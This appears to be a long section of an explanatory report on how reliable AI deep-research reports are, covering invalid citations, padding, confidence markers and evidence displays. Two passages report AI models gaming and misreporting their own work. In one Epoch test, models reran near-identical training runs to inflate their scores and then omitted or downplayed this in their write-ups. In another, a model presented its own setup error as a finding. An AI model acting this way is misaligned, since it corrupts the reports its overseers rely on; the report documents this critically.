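There is some data on how well references are checked before publication, though it covers research papers rather than consultants' reports. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 97 researchers, with 94 valid responses, and found that 41.5% of authors copied reference entries without checking them and 76.7% of reviewers did not check references thoroughly. Almost three quarters of all respondents thought peer review was ineffective at catching citation errors.

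The samples are small, especially for reviewers. Only 30 reviewers answered, so 76.7% means 23 people. Even if they were a random sample, the true share could be from about 59% to 88%. The answers are also self-reported, and people may be reluctant to admit they skip checks. Copying an entry unchecked is not always risky, since an entry from a publisher's website is much safer than one from a chatbot.

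Xu and colleagues also searched for untraceable references in 56,381 papers from AI and computer security conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Their software compared the title of each reference with academic databases and the web, and people then checked the 2,530 references it flagged. They confirmed that 739 were invalid. These appeared in 604 papers, or 1.07% of the papers searched. The share was 1.61% in 2025, up from an average of 0.89% in the previous five years.

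These results are much less alarming than the consulting cases. About 99% of the papers had no confirmed invalid reference, and only about one reference in 3,000 was invalid. But the researchers did not test whether real sources supported the claims, and the audits of AI research reports found unsupported claims more often than invalid references. The figures also don't show how well review works, because nobody knows how many invalid references the authors and reviewers removed beforehand. Some invalid references predate ChatGPT, so AI can't be responsible for all of them.

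### Why the discovered cases don't give a rate

Nobody has audited a random sample of consultants' reports. GPTZero uses an automated search to find suspicious documents, so its cases show that serious failures happen but not how common they are. Well-known firms may be overrepresented because their mistakes make better news. Many faulty reports may also go unnoticed, particularly internal ones that outsiders can't read.

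GPTZero also benefits from finding errors, since its investigations advertise its software. Fortune (2026) reports the company's claim that its citation checker is more than 99% accurate. In the KPMG audit, however, GPTZero describes a tool that catches 99 of 100 flawed citations but has a higher rate of false alarms, because it flags anything it can't verify online. In the study by Xu and colleagues, which used a different program, 71% of the flagged references were false alarms.

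The evidence on the consulting reports comes from more than GPTZero's software. Anyone can compare GPTZero's published lists with the sources, and several of the organisations KPMG described disputed the claims. GPTZero's estimates of whether AI wrote a passage are weaker evidence, since such detectors can mistake human writing for AI text.

### Review rules after the errors

The clearest official response came from Newfoundland and Labrador. Before the story about Deloitte's plan appeared, a spokesperson for the premier said the government was not prioritizing a review of its AI policies. Afterwards, the premier's office asked a department to work out guidelines and promised that any use of AI in government would be subject to "strict review, human verification, and transparent quality controls". The office did not say who would check the references or how many they would check. The health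 department said it would act once Deloitte had finished reviewing the citations, according to Global News.

Deloitte Canada said it would keep developing its governance of AI, and KPMG pointed to its existing guidelines, but neither announced a specific new check. In academic publishing, Xu and colleagues note that *Nature*, *Science* and the engineering publisher IEEE require authors to disclose their use of AI, and that the organizers of the 2026 ICLR conference on machine learning warned against fabricated citations. Reviewers can use these disclosures to decide where to look for errors, but someone still has to open the sources to find them.

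Lack of time is a poor excuse for not checking a short reference list. One person could have checked KPMG's 45 references in a little over two hours, at three minutes each. At ten minutes each, to allow for the missing web addresses, the job would have taken a working day. Automatic checks would help with longer lists, and 70.2% of the researchers surveyed by Xu and colleagues strongly supported them. But a program that only tests whether sources exist would have missed most of the false claims that GPTZero found in PwC's reports.

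Checking a small random sample of references would not be enough, because it can easily miss a few fabricated ones in a long list. To rule out invented sources, a firm has to check that every source exists. It then has to compare at least the claims behind its main recommendations with what the sources say.

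## Are the reports padded and generic?

In 2025, experienced users criticized AI research reports as shallow or poorly matched to the request. In late 2026, the best models still have trouble identifying what matters, though it is less clear whether they still pad their reports. The 2025 complaints below are about full reports, but each comes from a single user. The 2026 tests cover research work more broadly, including short articles, charts and study designs.

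### Four different complaints

Suppose a transport planner asks an agent whether to replace the parking on one street with a protected cycle lane. The report could disappoint in four ways:

- It makes the same point about safety in the introduction, two later sections and the conclusion.
- It explains what a protected lane is, which any planner knows.
- It gives a small survey as much space as a ten-year study, so the planner can't tell which finding matters more.
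- It covers cycle lanes across Europe and barely mentions the street.

An editor could cut the repetition without knowing who will read the report. The definition is harder to judge, because a new councillor might need it. Shortening the report would not solve the other two problems, since a one-page answer can also rely on the wrong study or address the wrong question.

Padding can be hard to notice at first. In *A Bear Case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Ruthenis (2025) recalls that some summaries by OpenAI's agent felt "so information-dense and intelligent". That impression wore off with experience, and most of the text turned out to be "just AI slop underneath". This is one reader's memory, in a post arguing that language models are overrated.

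Ruthenis also suggests that such text can seem clever because, when a passage has several possible meanings, readers choose one that makes sense to them and credit the model with it. A planner with a particular junction in mind might find the sentence "success depends on local conditions" perceptive, even though it contains no information about that junction.

### Poor judgement and poor fit

In *The Deep Research problem* (February 2025), the technology analyst Benedict Evans checked a sample report from OpenAI's product page. Its table of smartphone adoption gave Japan's split as 69% iPhone and 31% Android, and cited Statcounter and Statista. Statcounter measures web traffic, so it overstates the share of phones that people use heavily, and Statista republishes other companies' data.

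Statcounter had not shown 69% for more than a year. Statista's figures, from the research firm Kantar, were almost the reverse of those in the table, at 63% Android and 36% iPhone. A Japanese regulator's survey found that about 53% of phones in use were Android and 47% were iPhones.

The report gives a wrong number that its cited source doesn't support, and Evans also objects to the choice of sources. "Adoption" could mean sales, phones in use, share of use or spending on apps, and each requires different data, so a careful analyst would settle the meaning first. Evans examined only one number closely, so the test doesn't give an error rate, but OpenAI had chosen this report to advertise its product.

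In *The shallowness of Deep Research*, Adam Kucharski, who studies epidemics, describes a report that did not fit his request. In early 2025, he asked OpenAI's agent to collect published measurements of antibodies against a variant of the COVID-19 virus. He asked for a data file with the raw measurements and the time since vaccination.

The data file was disappointing because it missed an obvious starting point, a paper by Kucharski's own team with hundreds of such measurements in its supporting data. The agent also wrote a long summary, which Kucharski considered acceptable as an overview of a few papers but "not the correct response to the original problem". A reader from outside the field might have taken the summary's length as a sign of a thorough search.

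Kucharski uses the words "too generic" about PhD proposals that applicants had copied from ChatGPT, not about the research agent's reports. He expected proposals written with the agent to score a little better, but not well enough to be shortlisted.

Even an accurate report may not suit the reader's purpose. In August 2025, the librarian Aaron Tay wrote in *What Academic "Deep Research" Is Really For* that he probably wouldn't use a generated literature review directly, even after correcting its errors. A researcher usually writes a review to lead up to a specific research question, so a neutral survey of the field would still need rewriting. A more detailed request might help here, but it would not have helped Kucharski, who had already specified the data file's columns.

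### Who benefits from an overview?

All four critics also see a use for these reports. Kucharski would consider using one to check for anything he had missed. Ruthenis calls them great as overviews of a field if the reader doesn't need them to be complete or correct in every detail.

The critics disagree about whether the reports save experts time. Evans thinks an expert who needs a 20-page report could finish it in a couple of hours instead of a couple of days, because an expert can fix all the mistakes. In Ruthenis's experience, it would be easier for an expert to write the report from scratch than to rewrite the agent's version. Neither timed the work. The answer may depend on what is wrong with the draft, since an expert can replace a wrong figure quickly but may have to start again if the report is organized around the wrong points.

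Tay thinks the reports are most useful to people new to a field. They can use a report to learn the field's main ideas, papers and researchers, and then read the papers. Beginners are the least able to spot errors, but Tay argues that a few unsupported claims do little harm to someone who wants only an overview and plans to read further.

That is a good defence of careful use, but typical use may be less careful. In the Asta logs discussed earlier, users rarely opened a cited paper. If newcomers stop at the overview, they won't discover its errors later. The overview can also be wrong if the agent missed an important study, even when every claim has a sound citation.

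Tay also values the search more than the prose. Academic research agents search repeatedly, by keyword, by meaning and by following citations, while a language model judges which papers are relevant. Tay says this consistently finds more of the relevant papers and fewer irrelevant ones than a single search by meaning. He imagines a version of Google Scholar that searches this way and returns only a ranked list.

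Padding does little harm to a reader who wants only the list of papers. But the search can fail too, as Kucharski's missing dataset shows. Tay prefers specialized academic tools to general ones such as OpenAI's agent, so his praise for the search and Kucharski's complaint are about different products.

### Do newer models have the same problems?

The agents these critics used are now old. The best recent evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The output had to meet Epoch's standards for its employees.

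Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement. The researchers caution that the models may have met mostly the easier requirements.

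Two of the mistakes resemble the complaints from 2025. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models instead of a flaw in its own setup. In a long report, a mistake like this could end up in the summary, where many readers would see it without looking for the cause.

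Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but produced a chart with too much information to communicate well. An Epoch designer given the same task made a simple one. Extra information in a chart, like padding in a report, makes the main point harder to find.

Epoch tested six newer models in November, and none met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to review its own report may not solve the problem.

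These results come from one organisation with its own standards. The tasks also differ from typical deep research requests, so the scores don't show what share of a report is useful. But writing any report involves choosing the key findings, and the test suggests that AI stayed weak at this even as its other abilities improved greatly.

Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar gap in political science. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, they report that the newest models' study designs were better than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but their research questions mostly were not. They also mention broader analyses in which AI is better at directing its own research than human experts are. Models may therefore have good judgement in some kinds of research but not others.

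It is harder to tell whether the other complaints still apply. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that testers found Fable 5.2 communicates more clearly than earlier Fable models. This suggests the writing has improved, but the claim comes from the company that sells the model and doesn't show how repetitive its reports are. The agents that Wu and colleagues tested in November 2026 differed widely in their evidence scores, which partly reflect the quality of sources, so Evans's complaint probably applies more to some products than to others.

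General quality scores can easily miss padding. If graders only check whether a report contains a list of required points, extra pages can't lower the score and may raise it. Researchers could test for padding more directly by asking people who know the subject to mark each claim as new and relevant, already known, repeated or irrelevant. The number of new and relevant claims per thousand words would measure how dense the report is for that audience. Newcomers to the subject would probably mark fewer claims as already known.

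### How padding makes errors harder to find

Evans points out that a table saves no time if the reader has to check every number in it. Padding makes this worse by adding claims the reader doesn't need but can't immediately set aside.

In the earlier example, a manager's decision depends on five of the 60 claims in a report, and each claim has one citation. Suppose that 45 of the claims are background the manager already knew and that the five important ones are among the other 15. At three minutes a source, leaving out the background would cut the time for a full check from three hours to 45 minutes.

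Cutting the background also makes a random check more useful. If the manager checks five claims, the chance of missing all five important ones falls from 64% to 8%. This helps most when the reader can't yet tell which claims matter.

Padding could also make a report look more reliable than it is. Well-known facts appear in many sources, so an agent should find support for them more easily than for a precise, unusual figure. Suppose the sources support 43 of the 45 background claims but only 9 of the other 15. The support rate would be 87% for the whole report and 60% for the claims that the manager didn't already know.

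If the manager checked five random claims from the whole report, all five would pass 48% of the time, compared with only 4% if they were drawn from the 15 claims. These support rates are invented, but the effect occurs whenever background claims are easier to support. Readers should set aside anything they already knew before a spot check and sample from the rest.

Padding doesn't always increase trust. In the experiments on length, people were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but Ruthenis lost confidence after learning to recognize the agent's style. Regular users may therefore become more sceptical, while people who read only a few reports keep their first impression. Padding might also bore readers into skimming past important claims instead of checking them.

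### Would shorter or layered reports help?

One defence of long reports is that few people need to read them from start to finish. Readers can use the table of contents or search for a word, as they would in a reference book. Background that one reader skips may be what another needs, and some repetition helps people who go straight to one section. For such readers, a long report may be more useful than a short one that doesn't cover their question.

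People do seem to read selectively. Asta's reports are already layered, with each section folded under a short summary, and users often left the introduction closed. But Haddad and colleagues did not compare this format with an ordinary long report or a short one, so we can't tell from the logs whether layers help people find errors. Selective readers may also miss a warning about weak data if it is in a section they never open.

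Tay describes another approach, in which the tool produces aids for learning about a field instead of continuous prose. Undermind, an academic research agent, has separate sections for a timeline, foundational papers and neighbouring work. It finds the foundational papers by checking which ones the relevant papers cite most. This relies less on a language model's judgement, but it favours older papers because they have had more time to collect citations.

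Undermind also offers ready-made requests for a suggested reading order, the points where experts disagree and the quality of the evidence. Readers can ask for these when they need them instead of receiving everything in one document. Tay finds these features useful but doesn't report testing whether people learn more or make fewer mistakes with them.

A shorter report still depends on the agent's judgement about what to leave out, and so does the summary at the top of a layered report. If the agent puts the wrong finding in the summary, a reader who stops there will miss any contrary evidence further down. This is a serious concern because, in Epoch's results, the tested models did poorly at picking out the key findings.

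Readers can do part of that job themselves. Before opening the report, the manager could list the five facts the decision depends on, then search the full text for each one. The report's length would matter less, and a missing fact would be easier to notice.

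## Does it help to mark how sure each claim is?

Marking doubtful claims can help people reject wrong answers, but it can also make them reject correct ones. In the experiment with the clearest result, phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" reduced overreliance without removing it. Labels, percentages and coloured text have had small or mixed effects. All these experiments used short AI answers, so their results may not apply to long AI research reports.

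### Can an agent tell which of its claims are weak?

A mark is only useful if the confidence score behind it is informative. The simplest way to get a score is to ask the model, which can reply in words or with a percentage. A language model also computes a probability for each word it writes. But as Kim, Liao and colleagues point out in *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), this may not match how likely the claim is to be correct, which is what readers want to know. In the research they reviewed, models were often overconfident.

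Those results may be out of date. According to Turner's *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (2026), two Stanford researchers retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models. Most of the findings had weakened or no longer held within 15 months of publication.

Another way to estimate confidence in a claim is to run the agent several times and count how often the claim appears. OpenAI's launch figures for its research agent suggest that agreement between runs is evidence that an answer is right. On GAIA, a set of real-world questions with short answers, a single run was right 67.4% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the consensus of 64 runs. On the hardest questions, the figures were 47.6% and 58.0%. But repeated runs can share a mistake if they all find the same bad page. The method is also harder to apply to reports, since a claim may be missing from one run only because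 that report covered something else.

The agent can also count how many independent sources agree. Suppose that each source gives the right figure 80% of the time and otherwise gives the same wrong one, and that both figures were equally likely beforehand. If three independent sources agree, the chance that they are right is

0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) ≈ 98%.

If two of the sources copied the third, the chance is still 80%. An agent that counts links instead of independent sources would therefore be too confident. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, Gemini's agent endorsed a planted false conclusion twice as often when it had three planted documents instead of one.

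### How to measure calibration

To measure calibration, researchers group claims by stated confidence, then compare that confidence with the share of claims in each group that were correct. Here is an invented example for a report with 100 claims.

| Stated confidence | Claims | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 42 | 84% |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| 60% | 20 | 9 | 45% |

The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of claims in each group:

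0.5 × 0.11 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.115.

The agent is overconfident by 11.5 percentage points on average, but its scores are still useful because the claims with lower scores are wrong more often. An agent that gave every claim a score of 72% would be perfectly calibrated, since 72 of the 100 claims are correct, but the reader couldn't use its scores to decide which claims to check.

The measurement also depends on whether "correct" means that a claim is true or only that its cited source supports it.

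### What do agents disclose?

In February 2025, OpenAI's new agent was poorly calibrated and had difficulty telling authoritative information from rumours, but the company expected both problems to improve quickly. FutureSearch, an AI company that tested the agent that month, found that it often gave wrong answers confidently when it should have expressed uncertainty.

On its current help page for deep research, OpenAI promises "fast, accurate results" and recommends using the citations to verify information. The page doesn't mention confidence or uncertainty, so it isn't evidence that calibration has improved. On a more general help page, OpenAI warns that answers to ambiguous or complex questions can be overconfident and advises users to verify important information.

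A model may not disclose a weakness in its work even if it recognizes it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 tried to invent a method for training language models, each with 3,000 hours of graphics processor time. The target was the improvement achieved by a recent human method that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that improvement, and Fable 5 achieved none.

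Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which let chance variation make their results look better. Their logs show that they recognized this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns. Owen and Bye don't determine whether this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

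These were write-ups of the models' own experiments, not reports based on web searches, but they still show a limit of marking claims one by one. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups contained no direct falsehoods but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known or both. Each sentence could have had a high confidence score even though the write-up as a whole misled the reader.

### The test a marker must pass

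Marking claims as uncertain helps if it lowers reliance on wrong claims more than on right ones. This can happen because the agent marks mostly wrong claims, or because the marks prompt readers to look more closely and find out which marked claims are wrong. When researchers mark right and wrong answers equally often, they test only whether the marks prompt readers to look more closely.

Kim and colleagues tested this with 404 people, who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers based on real ones from Microsoft's Copilot, and half of the answers they saw were wrong. One group saw the answers without any expression of doubt. In two others, half of the answers, chosen at random, began with an expression of doubt, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems") and impersonal for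 the other ("It's not clear, but it seems"). The fourth group had no AI.

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less often (74.8% of the time, down from 80.9%) and answered more questions correctly (72.8%, up from 63.9%). Doubt phrased impersonally had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. People without AI answered 74.2% correctly, so first-person doubt mostly offset the accuracy lost by using an AI that was wrong half the time.

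An exploratory analysis separates the questions the AI answered correctly from those it got wrong. The table shows how often participants gave the correct answer.

| What participants saw | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never expressed doubt | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answer without doubt | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answer with doubt | 89.2% | 52.0% |
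| Impersonal group, answer without doubt | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, answer with doubt | 83.1% | 48.0% |

Both wordings of doubt reduced agreement with wrong answers more than with right ones. Within the first-person group, doubt lowered agreement with wrong answers by 8.4 points and with right answers by 3.0. The gap was smaller for the impersonal wording, which lowered agreement with wrong answers by 15.2 points and with right answers by 11.7. Even with first-person doubt, people accepted 48% of the wrong answers.

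Passing the test isn't enough to make a marker worthwhile, because most claims in a good report are correct. Suppose a mark lowers agreement with wrong claims by *a* points and with right claims by *b*. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, marking helps only when the share of marked claims that are wrong is greater than

b / (a + b).

The threshold is 26% (3.0 / 11.4) for first-person doubt and 43% for impersonal doubt. If an agent were right 90% of the time and expressed first-person doubt at random, readers' accuracy on the marked claims would fall by about 2 points. These thresholds are rough because they come from small groups and an exploratory analysis, but they show why markers need to be based on a good confidence score.

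Participants in the first-person group reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of the others, but they did not click on the AI's links significantly more often. They rated their willingness to use the system again at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 in the group that saw no expressions of doubt. A company might therefore hesitate to add such phrases even if they helped its users.

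### Labels, percentages and colours

In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues compared several visual markers in an experiment with 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw a screenshot of one short chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong at random, and it came with one of these:

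- no marker
- a small label for high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons showing sources
- source icons with a phrase such as "plant experts agree" or advice to double-check.

No marker design significantly changed how accurate people thought the answer was, compared with the other designs or with no marker. Among only the answers marked with high or low confidence, low confidence reduced perceived accuracy from 3.77 to 3.62 on a five-point scale. This effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. Unlike first-person doubt, these markers therefore show no sign of helping people discover which answers are wrong, so any benefit would depend entirely on low-confidence markers being placed on the answers that are wrong.

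Even perfectly placed markers might not help much. People rated right answers 0.155 points higher than wrong ones regardless of the marker. If every right answer had a high-confidence marker and every wrong answer a low-confidence one, the two effects would add up to a gap of only about 0.3 points. But participants couldn't click on anything and had no decision to make, which may have weakened the effects. The researchers also measured participants' opinions rather than their reliance on the answers.

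After rating the answer, participants learned whether it was right. Trust fell by an average of 1.4 points on the five-point scale if the answer was wrong and rose by 0.5 if it was right. Trust fell more if a wrong answer had been marked as high confidence, so Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious markers may be preferable. But an agent that marks more claims as doubtful will usually mark more correct ones too, which can do more harm than good, as the earlier calculation shows.

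Readers may also misunderstand the marks. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29, who interpreted a percentage in different ways: the chance that the answer was right, the share of it that was accurate, or how closely it followed its source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. In a long cited report, readers could therefore see a score for how well a source supports a claim and think it shows how likely the claim is to be true.

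Colour highlighting has produced conflicting results. In the experiment by Li and Aral described earlier, one group saw AI search answers with highlighting. Some answers, chosen at random, had only their low-confidence text marked in orange, while the rest also had their high-confidence text marked in green. Trust and willingness to share fell with both versions. Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether the confidence is high or low, but no version used green without orange, so the orange may have caused the whole fall. They identified only two of the nine answers as faulty, so most of the lost trust probably concerned sound answers. The overall result doesn't show whether trust fell more for the faulty answers, so we can't tell from it whether the highlighting passes the test.

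Warren and colleagues cite two other experiments from 2025. In one, by Hyo Jin Do and colleagues, highlighting based on factual accuracy increased trust and made answers easier to verify. In the other, by Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson, highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. Highlighting uncertain passages helped overall only if the drop in overreliance was larger than the rise in rejected correct answers.

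### Do unmarked claims seem verified?

If an agent marks some claims as doubtful, readers might assume that it has verified the rest. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed took a "very confident" label to mean that the AI had double-checked the answer. A participant in Kim and colleagues' experiment assumed that the AI was usually correct when it seemed confident.

The results in the table above don't show that marking only some claims increases overreliance on the rest. When the AI was wrong but expressed no doubt, people in the impersonal group did about as well as those who never saw any doubt (32.8% and 33.0% correct). People in the first-person group did better (43.6%), perhaps because the doubt in other answers had made them more careful. Kim and colleagues did not test these differences for significance. Half of the answers those groups saw expressed doubt, whereas a report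 might mark only a few of its claims. It is therefore conjecture that unmarked claims in a long report would seem verified.

None of these experiments tested a blanket caveat, such as a warning that AI can make mistakes, so the claim that readers ignore such caveats is also conjecture. But even if readers do read one, it can't help them tell which claims are weak, because it applies equally to every claim. Some may see it as legal protection. A few participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues thought the AI expressed doubt to avoid liability or protect its reputation.

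### Marks as a guide to checking

Confidence marks may help readers decide what to check more than what to believe. One interviewee, for example, wanted a confidence score to help decide "how much research I should put in myself".

Suppose that 15 of the 60 claims in a report are unsupported, and that the agent marks 12 of these as uncertain, along with 9 of the 45 supported claims. A reader who has time to check ten claims would find 2.5 unsupported ones on average by choosing at random, but 5.7 by choosing from the 21 marked claims. Three of the 39 unmarked claims would still be unsupported, so an important claim needs checking even if it has no mark.

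The advantage disappears if the marks are poorly placed. If the agent marked a fifth of the supported claims and a fifth of the unsupported ones, ten checks among the marked claims would find 2.5 unsupported ones on average, the same as checking at random.

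## Does it help to put the evidence beside each claim?

People can check a claim faster when the relevant source passages are shown beside it than when they have to search the whole source. They are faster still with an AI-written explanation in the same place, but in one experiment the explanation led people to accept far more wrong answers. The experiments with readers used short AI answers and drafts. The only test on long AI research reports measured their citations and involved no readers.

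Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, who audited nine AI products, recommend that fewer than 10% of relevant statements lack support from any listed source and that fewer than 5% of listed sources go uncited in the text. None of the five research agents they tested met the 10% limit.

Meeting these limits would make reports better, but it wouldn't help readers find the remaining errors. A report with 200 relevant statements could contain 19 unsupported ones and still pass.

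### Matching claims to sources

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, present an interface that shows which claims in an AI answer match its sources and what the answer leaves out. It works in three steps:

1. Before anyone asks a question, a language model splits the source papers into single, checkable claims. A similarity search then attaches sentences from the same paper to each claim as evidence.
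2. When a user asks a question, one model writes an answer from the papers and another splits the answer into claims.
3. The system selects the paper claims that are relevant to the question, and a model pairs them with answer claims that have the same meaning.

Clicking on a claim in the answer brings up the matching claim from a paper and its evidence. Relevant paper claims that the answer omits appear on red cards, and a bar shows how many the answer includes. This can expose a fault that ordinary citation checks miss, such as leaving out a study's main limitation while describing its result correctly. But the system only covers the papers it has been given, so no red card would appear for an important paper that the research agent overlooked.

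The researchers tested PaperTrail on 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each person edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words, one with PaperTrail and one with a simpler interface that showed the source text behind a highlighted sentence. One draft compared four papers on Mars exploration, and the other defended one of those papers against likely criticism. Participants could ask a chatbot about the papers as they worked.

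Average trust in the language model was 3.68 on a seven-point scale with PaperTrail and 4.22 with the simpler interface (d = 0.44, p = 0.015). To measure reliance, the researchers compared the edited text with the original draft, ignoring common words:

Reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced) / (words in the longer version).

If someone replaced 40 of the 200 words counted in a draft, reliance would be 0.8. Average reliance was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, not a significant difference (p = 0.313). People trusted the model less with PaperTrail but kept about as much of its text.

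Martin-Boyle and colleagues offer three explanations. Learning a new interface may have taken time participants needed for editing, since they had about 20 minutes per task and each new question took around 90 seconds to answer. Participants may also have trusted PaperTrail to warn them of problems, which would offset their doubts about the model. Or the display may have reassured some people and alarmed others, so the effects on their editing cancelled out. More than half the participants mentioned the lack of time, so the first explanation is the best supported. They also rated PaperTrail as less usable than the simpler interface.

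The study's design may also explain the result. PaperTrail analysed the chatbot's answers, but the researchers measured reliance on a separate draft that PaperTrail had not marked up. Participants who saw a gap in an answer still had to work out whether the draft had the same problem. The measure also counts words rather than errors, so someone who corrected one crucial figure would appear to rely heavily on the draft. Nobody assessed whether the edited texts were more accurate, so the drop in trust doesn't show that people became better at judging what to trust.

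### Where the sources appear

A simpler approach is to change where readers see the sources. He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think*, randomly assigned 372 people to one of four displays:

- a list of sources that stayed closed until the reader opened it
- cards that appeared when the mouse moved over a citation
- a list of cards at the end of each answer
- a sidebar with each card next to its citation.

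Participants wrote a short essay on a policy question, such as whether the United States should provide universal health care. They had to ask an AI at least four questions and cite at least four sources. The AI's answers contained about 26 citations per participant.

People opened sources most often with the closed list, 4.5 times on average, compared with 2.6 for the sidebar, 2.2 for the list at the end and 1.2 for the pop-up cards. Average reading time for the whole task ranged from 23 seconds with the pop-up cards to 69 seconds with the closed list. The previews on the cards may have given some readers enough information, so fewer clicks don't necessarily mean a worse display. But even 69 seconds is very little time to check the evidence behind an essay.

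The display had no significant effect on trust, essay length, or the number of citations in the essays, but it did affect how GPT-5.1 scored them for critical thinking. When the AI cited few sources, essays written with the sidebar scored lower than those written with the closed list, but their scores improved as the AI cited more. The two displays had equal estimated scores at about 18 citations.

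This suggests that a sidebar could be useful for heavily cited reports, but the evidence is indirect. The number of citations wasn't randomly assigned, so people who saw more may have differed in other ways. He and Liu also measured the quality of the arguments, not whether people repeated false claims.

### Passages or explanations?

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether supporting information helps people catch errors. They had 162 US adults judge 15 short AI answers to questions about three science news articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs most relevant to the answer, and a third had an explanation written by a language model.

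| Supporting information | Time per answer | Correct judgements | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 86% | 91% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 83% | 84% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 81% | 98% | 40% |

The last two columns are estimates from the published averages. If *a* is the share of right answers that people accepted and *w* the share of wrong ones, then

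accepted = 0.7a + 0.3w

correct judgements = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − w).

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives w = (accepted − correct judgements + 0.3) / 0.6. People with explanations accepted 86.5% of all answers and judged 80.8% correctly, so they accepted about 60% of the wrong ones.

The explanations badly impaired error detection, even though the differences in overall accuracy were not significant. Most answers were right, so someone who accepted all of them would still have scored 70%. The paragraphs were a better compromise, although people who saw them also rejected more right answers than those who saw the full article.

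The explanations may have done so much harm because the researchers had told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. Even so, it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong. A model told to look for faults or argue both sides might help more.

All three groups were similarly accurate on simple facts, but on lists and summaries, people given the full article were significantly more accurate than those given explanations, with those given paragraphs in between. Many important claims in research reports combine information like lists and summaries do, so readers may need more context than a short excerpt provides.

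### A grid of claims and evidence

*EVIDENCELENS* (Gu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a grid for checking AI answers about company finances. Each row is a claim, and each column is a piece of evidence from a text, table or chart. Each cell shows whether the evidence supports the claim, partly supports it, contradicts it or only provides context.

In one example, an AI attributes a rise in a company's profit margin to greater efficiency and adds that one-off items were not a major factor. The row for the claim about one-off items shows a footnote about the sale of an asset, a jump in other income and a spike in the third quarter. An ordinary citation would point only to the source the AI had chosen.

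The system also ranks claims by how urgently they need checking:

priority = 0.5 × max(0, confidence − support) + 0.3C + 0.1M + 0.1E.

Here *C* is 1 if any evidence contradicts the claim, *M* is 1 if all the evidence is of one type, and *E* is 1 if the claim is an explanation with weak support. Otherwise, each is 0. For example, suppose a factual claim has a confidence of 0.9 and more than one type of evidence. With a support score of 0.6 and some contradictory evidence, its priority would be 0.45. With a support score of 0.8 and no contradictory evidence, its priority would be 0.05.

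Gu and colleagues propose an evaluation but don't report one, so it is unknown whether the grid helps people find errors. They expect the grid to need grouping or folding for answers with 20 or more claims. A report with 60 claims and 60 sources would need a grid of 3,600 cells.

*VizCopilot* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested a related display with 14 people. The display mapped the documents available to a chatbot and highlighted the ones it had retrieved. The map helped people notice and correct a poor selection of documents, but it had limits as a tool for verifying the answers.

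### Checking before the reader sees the report

An agent can also check its own citations before it delivers a report. Li and colleagues tested this on 72 Chinese legal research reports, using the three scores described earlier:

- Existence: a program looks up the law or court case in legal databases. One report cited a "Public Data Management Regulation" that the researchers could not trace.
- Fidelity: an LLM judge compares the report's description with the source. One report presented an argument as the court's conclusion, although the court had rejected it.
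- Applicability: the judge decides whether the source supports the particular claim. One report claimed that the usual right to revoke a gift doesn't cover a house given in a divorce agreement. It cited an article that sets out the usual right but no such exception.

A language model then revised the reports. The average trust score rose from 0.74 to 0.81 when the model received only the existence results, and to 0.89 when it received all three sets of results. Removing nonexistent sources therefore produced about half of the larger gain.

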